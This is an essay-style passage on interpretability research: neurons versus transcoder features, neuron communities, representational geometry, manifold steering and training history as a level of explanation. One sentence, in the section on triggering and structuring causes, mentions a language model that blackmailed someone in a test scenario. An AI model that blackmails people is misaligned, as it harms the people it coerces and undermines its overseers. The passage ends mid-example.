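In newer language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. Its activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and researchers often count the two signs, or "poles", as separate units. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata contrasts this with an automated study from 2023 that could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

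The essay also reinterprets the best-known evidence for superposition. Cammarata and Olah had found the circuit in which an image classifier seemed to spread its car feature over dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car from that combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does. On this account, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things first detected one thing and then came to detect related things as well. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

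The 90% is a preliminary estimate, and Cammarata says it depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation still counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages. Someone could reasonably call that one job or several.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neuron descriptions by what they predict in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many separate blocks of neurons. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations predicted from the descriptions could also replace a neuron's real ones, at least where it fired strongly, and repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing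 it. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a vague description is often enough to rule out random text. "Text about green" would have passed for both of Anthropic's "green" features, although only one of them affected the answer about grass. Repairing the damage from a missing neuron is a harder test, since it requires the right activation on each token. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. It calls for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Such cases matter for safety because people want explanations that still hold when a model is given unfamiliar input.

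Even if each neuron is readable, a model may use too many at once for a person to follow. Tigges and colleagues found that they could remove the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks and increase the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has far more neurons.

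### Do features collapse into neurons?

The strongest evidence that features are redescribed neurons comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski. They compared each feature in 13 transcoders with the neurons it was supposed to replace. A feature matched a neuron if it responded to nearly the same direction in the input and added nearly the same direction to the output. In the later layers, matching features were a minority in most dictionaries but typically accounted for more than half of all feature activations.

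They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features that appeared in both. The results below are for one Gemma 3 4B layer with 20,480 neuron poles.

| Features in the dictionary | Features that appeared in both runs | Share of these that matched a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
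| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

A million features thus included only about as many stable ones as the layer has neuron poles. Most stable features in the smaller dictionaries were close copies of neurons, but about half of those in the largest matched no neuron, so something besides neurons may also be stable.

In a separate case study of addition, removing the contributions of features that matched known arithmetic neurons cut a model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from only the most active neurons. With a simple trained correction to the output, these models predicted the original model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, although they reconstructed its activations less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn may therefore make little difference to the model's behavior.

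The same researchers found cases where neurons are poor units of description. Few features in the early layers matched neurons. When they looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none. For a prompt about the Russian word for "red", the model used three neurons that also responded to other things, whereas the transcoder combined small sets of neurons into features that responded only to red.

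Some neurons may have to be divided into smaller units. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a Gemma model that responded to both web styling and conversational prose, and splits it into 24 subunits, some with clearer patterns. The model has only 270 million weights, so it may show little about neurons in large models. Still, it is too early to say that every useful unit is a neuron.

### Groups of neurons

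The intermediate level might instead consist of groups of neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for recurring groups without deciding in advance what the groups should do. They found the most influential neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and used a program to divide the resulting network of links into "communities".

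One community had six neurons in six different layers, which together made the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". The researchers used KL divergence to measure how much removing neurons changed the model's predictions. It is zero when the predictions stay the same and grows as they differ more. Removing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. When the researchers instead kept those six, plus four others that are active on most kinds of text, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

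Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, because the others could make up for it. The group passes the intervention test even though each member, tested alone, seems to fail it. The group is also a larger part made of smaller ones, unlike transcoder features, which outnumber neurons, so it belongs to a higher level of organization in the ordinary sense.

Such groups cover only a fraction of what the model does. On 10.3% of new prompts, a community of at most 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer, and on only 3.3% could a community do this for twelve layers or more. There is also a problem similar to that of dictionary size, because the size of the communities depends on a setting. No single value suited every mechanism, so Shilov and colleagues combined the results from six values.

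### "Feature" as the name of a role

People who say that features are just neurons, or that groups of neurons should replace features, are making claims about units. "Feature" might instead name the role of carrying some content that the network uses. A neuron, a group of neurons or a direction could fill that role.

A model can represent the same content with a neuron at one point and a direction at the next. Arora and colleagues found neurons for Texas in layers 6 and 21 of Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, so between those layers any information about Texas from the earlier neuron has to travel as a direction in the stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition, or something like it, in the residual stream but not among neurons. Linsefors argues that saving space matters more in the stream, and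 that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read neurons directly and still need sparse autoencoders, or something similar, to read what passes between them.

The role reading fits the evidence best, since neither neurons nor learned directions do well in every case. But it makes features a poor candidate for a level of organization, because things of different sizes can fill the same role. It also requires some way to decide what a unit's content is.

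*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that is active for text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at what activates the neuron would find two unrelated subjects, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention that name.

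Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. This is compatible with the older finding that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because a neuron can respond to several things and still add one concept each time. The 1% and Cammarata's 90% also measure different things, since a neuron that contributes one concept at a time could still have several functions overall.

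The difference between what activates a neuron and what it adds may also matter in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used both to choose neurons. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering a model's behavior with the neurons' outputs worked about as well as using trained methods. What neurons add is particularly important in a search for goal-relevant structure, because two neurons that respond to the same situation can push a model toward different actions.

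## What does the geometry of representations show that single features do not?

A list of features can include one for Monday and one for Tuesday without showing that the two days are adjacent. A list of neurons has the same limitation, even when it's clear what each neuron does. Representational geometry describes such relations, and *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (2023) calls it a "useful intermediate level of description". Neuroscientists developed the standard way of measuring it to compare brains whose cells they couldn't match up.

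### Tables of distances

The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis in 2008. Researchers present a set of inputs, record the pattern of activity each one produces, and tabulate the distance between every pair of patterns (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, 2014). The table shows which differences between inputs a representation emphasizes and which it plays down.

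Suppose a layer has two neurons and we record their activations for three pictures. We then rotate the activations by 45 degrees, so each pair (a, b) becomes ((a − b) ÷ √2, (a + b) ÷ √2).

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 after rotation | Neuron 2 after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Dog | 4 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Car | 0 | 3 | −2.1 | 2.1 |

Before the rotation, neuron 1 looks like an animal detector and neuron 2 responds mainly to the car. Afterwards, neuron 2 responds to all three pictures and would be hard to label. But the distances between the pictures haven't changed. In both versions, the cat is √((4 − 0)² + (0 − 3)²) = 5 from the car, the dog is 4.5 from the car, and the cat and dog are 1 apart.

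Because the table doesn't record which neuron does what, researchers can compare systems that have no neurons in common. *Representational maps in the brain* describes how Kriegeskorte and coworkers compared people and monkeys looking at the same pictures of animate and inanimate objects, using brain scans from one species and single-cell recordings from the other. Nobody could match a point in a scan to a cell, but both kinds of data gave a table of distances between the pictures.

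The table of distances doesn't show which neurons carry the information. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, point out that the distances can be the same whether a distinction depends on a few selective neurons or on many. But if the noise is equal in every direction, the distances are enough to work out how well any distinction could be read from the activity.

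Kriegeskorte and Wei also give an example of what labels leave out, using a population of neurons that each respond best to a line at a certain tilt. If each neuron responds to only a narrow range of tilts, two lines 30 degrees apart may activate entirely different neurons, so their activation patterns are as far apart as those of two lines 90 degrees apart. If the ranges are wide, the activation patterns form roughly a circle, and lines 90 degrees apart produce patterns much further from each other than lines 30 degrees apart do. The neurons' preferred tilts could be identical in both cases, but wide ranges are better for telling large differences from small ones, while narrow ranges are better for detecting small differences.

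### Connected cells or a space of states

Neuroscientists disagree about whether shapes like these explain behavior or only summarize what the cells are doing. On the Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, explaining thinking means tracing signals through particular cells and their connections. On the Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield, who studied neural networks, thinking is movement through a space in which each point is a state of a whole population of cells, or the transformation of one such space into another.

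Hopfieldians accept that cells produce the representational space. They hold that the cells explain the space and the space explains the thought, much as a throw explains a ball's speed and the speed explains the broken window.

The best cases for describing populations of neurons involve properties that no single cell has. In one experiment, monkeys saw two pictures in sequence and later had to recognize the sequence or pick out the pictures. Researchers estimated the dimensionality of a neural population's activity, which is the number of independent ways it could vary, and found that it was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. The drop disappeared when the analysis left out responses to particular combinations of conditions. Dimensionality in this sense is a property of the population, so if the drop explains the errors, the explanation is about the population.

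Sherringtonians can answer that specific connections must have produced those responses, and that some cells seem to have their own functions, such as the grid cells that track an animal's position. Hopfieldians reply that learning shapes the population first and that such cells result from this. They also claim their approach applies more widely, because any circuit can be redescribed as movement through a space of states, while some movements may have no useful description in terms of connected cells.

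That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because if the description fits every network, the fact that it fits a particular one tells us very little about that network. Calling the whole calculation the algorithm had the same problem. A shape counts as a level of description only if it predicts something that could have turned out otherwise.

### A shape predicted in advance

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, made such a prediction. They generated text from hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move between hidden states and produce a token at each move. One of their examples repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who knows the cycle but starts reading at an unknown point has to work out which state comes next. The ideal method is Bayesian updating:

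new belief in state j ∝ sum over states i of (old belief in i × chance that i produces the token seen and leads to j)

The new beliefs are then scaled to add up to 1. A few steps give the following beliefs.

| Tokens seen so far | The 0 is due | The 1 is due | The random digit is due | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
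| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After "0, 1" the observer can't predict the next token but knows that the one after it will be 0. After "1, 0" the next token is just as uncertain, but the one after it has a 3/4 chance of being 1. Two beliefs can therefore give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For another three-state process, called Mess3, the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a figure that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next token would contain this figure. They trained a small one and used linear regression to look for a plane in its 64-dimensional residual stream that matched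 the beliefs. They found the fractal, and it became clearer during training. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle.

In Mess3, though, the beliefs and the next-token predictions have much the same geometry. A process with 36 distinct beliefs was a better test because many of those beliefs give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for most of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token predictions accounted for far less (R² = 0.31). The belief geometry did not appear in any single layer, only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

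The prediction was precise and could easily have failed, so its success is some of the best evidence that geometry can be more than a summary. But Shai and colleagues didn't change any activations, and they say they didn't directly test whether the transformer performs Bayesian updating. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the 36-belief task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task alone doesn't require this shape.

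### Changing a model's beliefs

Later work added the missing interventions. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open language models with sequences of 20,000 letters, in the form "F Q V F Q", from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models had not been trained on such processes. Linear probes recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

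Balcells and colleagues then overwrote the model's beliefs at the last ten letters with beliefs from a different history. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the model's prediction moved close to the one the new beliefs implied. It was often about as close as the unmodified model's prediction was to the correct one for its real history. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. Changes in early layers often didn't last, because later layers seemed to restore the original prediction.

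Each belief fixes a next-token prediction, so the intervention may have worked only through the part of the belief that concerns the next token. The rest of the belief is what would make it more than a next-token prediction. Balcells and colleagues could change that part and detect the change in later layers, but it is still unresolved whether the change affects predictions further ahead.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports similar interventions in transformers that model two interacting agents. Replacing the represented belief about either agent shifted the predictions to match. The researchers also mixed the old and new beliefs in varying proportions, and took the results as a sign that the transformers had learned how predictions depend on beliefs instead of memorizing cases.

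The geometry may also explain why separate directions are useful. If a process consists of three independent parts with three states each, a belief about every combination takes 26 numbers (27 probabilities that add up to 1), but separate beliefs about the parts take only six. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers represent such parts in perpendicular subspaces even when they have room to represent every combination. When the parts weren't independent, the transformers still began with separate representations, which lost some information, and only gradually added the dimensions needed to recover it.

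Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows the hidden states behind it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for groups of features whose activations fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. However, features that cover different ranges of a single variable can also look like the corners of a triangle without representing any mixture of possibilities. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test, and the paper presents that result as preliminary.

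### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's behavior, whereas the work on belief geometry started from a theory. When ordinary text has a fixed line width, Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks the lines in the right place. In the paper's main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the model starts a new line. To do this, the model must keep track of the characters so far, compare them with the line width, and allow for the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

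An attribution graph showed features for each of these quantities. Ten features tracked the character count, each responding to a range that overlapped its neighbors', such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. The overlap suggested to Gurnee and colleagues that the features were pieces of something continuous. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions of the residual stream captured 95% of the variation.

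A curve helps because the model has to compare two quantities. If it stored the count and the width as plain numbers, an attention head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without any signal that the line was nearly full. Suppose instead that both lie on a circle, with two degrees for each character. A head that turns the count by 10 degrees and then compares directions gets

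match = cos(2 × count + 10 − 2 × width)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when the count is five less than the width, whatever the width is. The attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues found work this way. They turn one curve to line up with the other at a small offset, and then attend to the previous line break as the end of the current line approaches.

A plain circle would not separate nearby character counts well enough. With a line width of 50, the match would be 1 at 45 characters and still 0.995 at 42. The model's curve bends through more dimensions, which keeps neighboring counts further apart, and the model uses several heads with different offsets. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the heads' summed outputs distinguish the two cases. Gurnee and colleagues predicted from the weights that each head would respond most strongly at its own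 distance from the end of the line, and measurements on text confirmed this.

They tested the curve by changing it. Removing its six dimensions from an early layer seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". The width and the count are goal-relevant structure of a modest kind because they determine where the line ends. Their role is similar to that of the target's position in the grid network.

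In this case the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing. The curve is simpler, because one shape and one rotation replace ten features and the connections between them. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra parts in the feature description a "complexity tax". But they needed the features to find the curve. Their first attempts, which used probes and interventions without the attribution graph, failed partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

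Groups of features can also form shapes. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) mapped the directions in sparse autoencoder dictionaries at three scales. At the smallest scale, some features form parallelograms, so that the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen". Removing irrelevant differences, such as word length, made these parallelograms easier to see. At the middle scale, features for mathematics and code gather in one region, which the paper compares to a lobe of the brain. At the largest scale, the cloud of features is stretched much more in some directions than in others, and this unevenness is greatest in the middle layers.

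This is a looser use of geometry than the other two. The patterns came from a search for structure, and the work does not explain why they form. The map shows where features lie, but not what would happen if someone moved them. It also describes the directions in a dictionary, and another dictionary might not give the same ones.

### When shape and computation come apart

Shapes are weaker evidence about computation than they appear, because one can often change without the other. In the example with three pictures, multiplying neuron 2's activations by ten increases the distance between the cat and dog from 1 to 10, and between the cat and car from 5 to about 30. If the next layer's weights from that neuron are divided by ten, the network's output does not change. Conversely, two networks could have the original table of distances while one uses neuron 1 to identify animals and the other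 uses neuron 2 to identify cars.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked this out fully for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. For any transformation Q that can be undone, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the activations between the two layers but not the output. They used this freedom to arrange a network's activations in the shape of an elephant without changing its output.

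ReLU networks have less freedom, because a nonlinear function separates their layers of weights. One can still reorder their neurons, rescale them by positive numbers, or add neurons whose outputs are unused. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network to recognize handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The adjusted network gave each training image the same label as before, although the strength of its outputs could change.

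Ordinary training probably doesn't produce shapes unrelated to the task, such as an elephant, and Braun and colleagues offer a reason. A network that has to keep working when its weights are slightly disturbed does best with small activations and small outgoing weights. In their linear networks, this requirement fixes every distance between representations, and the resulting shape reflects the task. Requiring the network to do well on new inputs or cope with noisy ones doesn't have this effect. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for nonlinear networks, where many geometries can serve the same function but certain constraints select those that scale each feature by its importance to the computation. So a shape is informative about a network's computation to the extent that training favors such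 solutions, which has to be checked.

The original and rotated versions of our layer have the same table of distances, but ReLU affects them differently. It leaves the original unchanged because no activation there is negative, but in the rotated version it turns the car's −2.1 into 0, and the distance from cat to car falls from 5 to 2.9. Distances are therefore an incomplete description wherever the next step acts on each neuron separately. They are a safer description of the residual stream, where researchers found the belief figures and the counting curve, because it has no preferred axes in principle.

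Two recent papers offer arguments for the link between shape and function. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular ways of comparing shapes in effect measure whether the best linear readouts from two systems would agree. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines representations as similar if the input can be reconstructed equally well from each, and proves that similar representations are equally good for any task derived from the input. Both results concern what later layers could do with a representation, and don't establish what a given network does with it.

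### Steering along the shape

An intervention can settle whether the model uses the shape, provided it tests the shape itself and not just its end points. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of a straight line between them is only 0.22 of the radius from the center, where no day lies. If the model uses the circle, moving its activations along this line should produce strange answers, whereas moving them around the circle should take them through Tuesday and Wednesday.

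In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and fitted one curve to the activations and another to the probabilities the model gave each answer. Both curves formed loops. The output curve forms a loop because the model gives most of its probability to one day and much of the rest to the days next to it.

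They then moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal ones.

| Task | Match between activation and output distances, along the curve | The same, in a straight line | Departure from normal outputs, along the curve | The same, in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
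| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, probability moved steadily from one day to the next. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single answer. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also found that steering in a straight line pushed a model's predictions away from the intended ones, while steering along the curve kept them closer.

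Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from a path through normal outputs, searching for activations that would produce it without requiring them to lie on the curve. The paths they found followed the curve much better than a straight line did for weekdays, months and letters, with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 compared with 0.23 to 0.42. The figures for ages were only 0.47 and 0.24. The backward search is somewhat weaker evidence, because they searched only within dimensions they had already chosen to fit the curve.

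The method also worked for a shape the model learned from its prompt. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and prompted the model with the words along a random walk over it. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet with the words in grid order. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the model's predictions up or down within the same column.

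These results are hard to explain if the curve is an artifact of how researchers plotted the activations. They also show what the model does at points between the days, which the features for single days would miss.

### Geometry as the representation half of Marr's question

In its best cases, a geometric description passes the tests for usefulness. One curve summarizes 150 character counts, and interventions along it have the predicted effects. At least in the residual stream, the description is accurate without specifying which neurons are involved. Geometry also describes structures larger than a neuron, ranging from a few dimensions of one layer to a shape that spans every layer.

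Geometry is a precise way of stating what a network's notation makes easy, so it belongs to the representation half of Marr's algorithmic level and doesn't raise a new kind of question. The counting curve makes it obvious when a line has five characters left, just as Arabic numerals make powers of ten obvious. The rotation performed by an attention head is one of the steps that make up the other half of that level.

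*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* cites a finding that recurrent networks with different designs solved a task by similar algorithms but with different geometry. This makes sense if representation and algorithm are separate halves of the algorithmic level, but would be a contradiction if geometry were the whole level. Two cash registers can likewise use the same algorithm, adding from the right and carrying, while one represents numbers in decimal and the other in binary.

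Comparing the geometry of representations may not reveal a model's goals. *Representation biases* (2025) describes networks trained on an easy task and a harder one together, whose representations looked very similar to those of networks trained only on the easy task. Someone comparing the geometry could have missed that half of the networks had learned a second task. A difference that determines a model's goals could be just as hard to see.

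The other weakness is that researchers usually knew what to look for. They could label every activation with a weekday, a character count or an ideal observer's belief, then check whether the labelled activations formed the expected shape. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the geometric approach becomes difficult for concepts without such an obvious scale. A model's goals may well be among these concepts, since nobody can yet label activations with what the model is trying to achieve.

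## Is training history a level of description?

Features, circuits and geometry all describe a network after training. Developers also have records of the training itself, including the examples they used, how they scored the network's answers, and often checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, argued that an account of this history belongs in Marr's scheme, above the computational level.

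Poggio had helped to devise that scheme. In a 1976 paper on the fly's visual system, Poggio and Werner Reichardt distinguished circuits, algorithms and behavior, and Marr then insisted on replacing behavior with computation. In 2012, Poggio thought Marr's book had left out how an animal learns its computations and how its species evolved the ability to learn them. His revised list has evolution at the top, followed by learning and development, computation, algorithms and hardware.

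The argument for the new levels is practical. Someone who knows how to make a machine learn to recognize objects can build one without knowing what algorithm it will end up using. Similarly, someone who knew how to evolve learning machines wouldn't need to understand their learning algorithms. Today's deep learning networks illustrate the first point, although Poggio dismisses such networks in the same paper as probably a distraction.

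Poggio printed two colleagues' objections at the end of the paper. Keith Nishihara pointed out that learning has a mathematical theory, particular algorithms and mechanisms in the brain. On this view, learning is a second process alongside vision, and Marr's three levels apply to both. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution is anything more than one kind of learning algorithm, and could not see how anyone could completely describe a complex system at the level of learning.

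Leibo's second point is hard to answer. We can predict every step the agent will take from a complete account of the grid network's algorithm, but much less from the fact that it was rewarded for reaching the target. With a full record of training, including the starting weights and every example in order, we could run the training again, but we would only get another copy of the network to describe. Poggio conceded that the alternatives might be more logical, but defended the list as a description of what scientists now count as understanding.

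*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies Marr's levels to the learning process, much as Nishihara suggested. One of its cases is DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play Atari video games. DQN's computational goal is to choose actions that earn the most reward. Its algorithm is Q-learning, which estimates the reward that will follow from each action and corrects the estimates during play. The implementation includes the neural network, the optimizer that adjusts its weights, and a store of past experience.

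The network is therefore a component of the learner, and we can ask Marr's questions about it separately. Doing the same for the grid network gives two sets of answers.

| Marr's level | The process that trains the grid network | The trained grid network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Find weights that earn a high score | Turn two positions into a step toward the target |
| Representation and algorithm | Try some steps, then shift each weight in the direction that would have improved the score | Subtract, drop negative differences, pick the largest |
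| Implementation | Training software and the chips it runs on | Sixteen weights and the arithmetic on one chip |

Reward appears only in the middle column. Someone who concludes that a trained agent wants reward may have mistaken the learner's goal for the network's.

Hamrick and Mohamed describe a related confusion about DQN. A critic who complains that DQN doesn't really know what a ball or a paddle is could mean that the learner's goal doesn't include discovering objects, or that this kind of network represents objects badly. These complaints need different answers.

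### Questions about the past

Biologists have long had a place for history in their explanations. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behavior, distinguished four questions about why an animal does something. We can ask them about the frog that snaps at a small moving disc:

- Causation: which cells and muscles produce the snap?
- Survival value: how does snapping at such things help the frog?
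- Ontogeny: how does the response develop during the frog's life?
- Evolution: how did it arise among the frog's ancestors?

Taborsky (2014) calls these four questions levels of analysis, and quotes Tinbergen's view that the study of behavior has to give them equal attention. They are levels only in the sense that they are different kinds of question. None is above another, and a biologist can ask all four about a single cell, the eye or the whole frog.

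Marr's questions are mostly about causation, although the "why" of the computational level comes close to survival value. Training history answers the question about ontogeny, or how the system developed. The changes developers make from one model to the next are loosely comparable to evolution. Poggio was therefore right that Marr's scheme leaves something out, but placing the missing part above the other levels makes it look like a more abstract answer to the same question, when it answers a separate one.

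The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a similar distinction between causes in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. When a room cools and the thermostat turns on the furnace, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever made the thermostat respond to a drop by turning on the furnace, such as an electrician's wiring. If the electrician had connected the thermostat to a bell instead, the same drop would have rung the bell.

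For a language model, the prompt is the triggering cause of an answer, and training is a large part of the structuring cause. People who ask why a model blackmailed someone in a test may want to know what in the scenario triggered the blackmail, or why the model was the kind that could respond to such a scenario with blackmail. A circuit shows how the prompt led to the answer, but not why training produced that circuit.

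### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, go further than Poggio and argue that we understand a network best through how it was made. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain from them how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording recommend explaining networks by their objective, architecture and learning rule, and suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

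Lillicrap and Kording's main argument is about whether a skill can be compressed into a few rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for playing Go well. They think object recognition is more like Go, because a network has to store so many separate facts about the world. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song, and no principle yields all of these facts.

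Lillicrap and Kording are also skeptical of intermediate descriptions. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, without following each atom, because the atoms are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past. Some neuroscientists hope for a similar description of the brain, but a brain cell may be unique and carry effects from the animal's whole life. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a mid-level model could be both compact enough to communicate and good enough to perform a complicated task, though they accept that a model that omits some detail could still make useful predictions.

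That concession covers most of what researchers have found since. The Dallas circuit and the character-counting curve are far from a working language model, but researchers can use them to predict what particular interventions will do. Lillicrap and Kording set a higher standard. They say a useful intermediate language should let people write a powerful network without training it. Olah and colleagues met that standard for one small part of an image classifier by setting the weights of its curve detectors by hand.

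Nobody can work out from a network's objective, architecture and training what the trained network will be like. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) compares explaining a network in terms of these three things to evolutionary and developmental explanations in biology, but acknowledges that the link from them to the finished network is "typically not rigorous".

A short recipe also leaves out the training data, which Lillicrap and Kording consider too large and varied to communicate. The data may matter most to someone trying to identify an agent's goals. A grid agent whose target was always in the top right corner could be trained with the same objective, architecture and learning rule as one whose target moved around, with only the data differing.

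### Stages and the learning coefficient

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network changes during training, using checkpoints saved along the way. Its questions, according to Barez and colleagues, include whether new abilities arrive through sudden transitions and what stages come before a given mechanism forms.

Much of this work uses singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. We can picture the loss, a measure of the network's average error, as the height of a landscape in which every point is a setting of the weights. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how much room there is near the bottom of a valley. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest, then for small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears,

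V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

Suppose a network has two weights, u and v. If the loss is u² + v², both weights must be near zero for the loss to be low. The settings with loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the loss is (u + v)², only the sum of the weights must be near zero. The settings with loss below ε then form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. Reducing ε to a hundredth of its value leaves 1% of the disc's area but 10% of the strip's. A lower λ means that more changes to the weights keep the loss low, and researchers treat it as a sign of a simpler solution.

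Watanabe's theory is about Bayesian inference, which gives every setting of the weights a probability and updates those probabilities as examples arrive. After n examples, the probability of a neighborhood of settings depends on its free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the loss at the bottom of the valley and log is the natural logarithm. A lower free energy means a higher probability. Since n grows much faster than log n, accuracy matters more relative to complexity as the number of examples increases.

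Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and a more accurate one has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 20.

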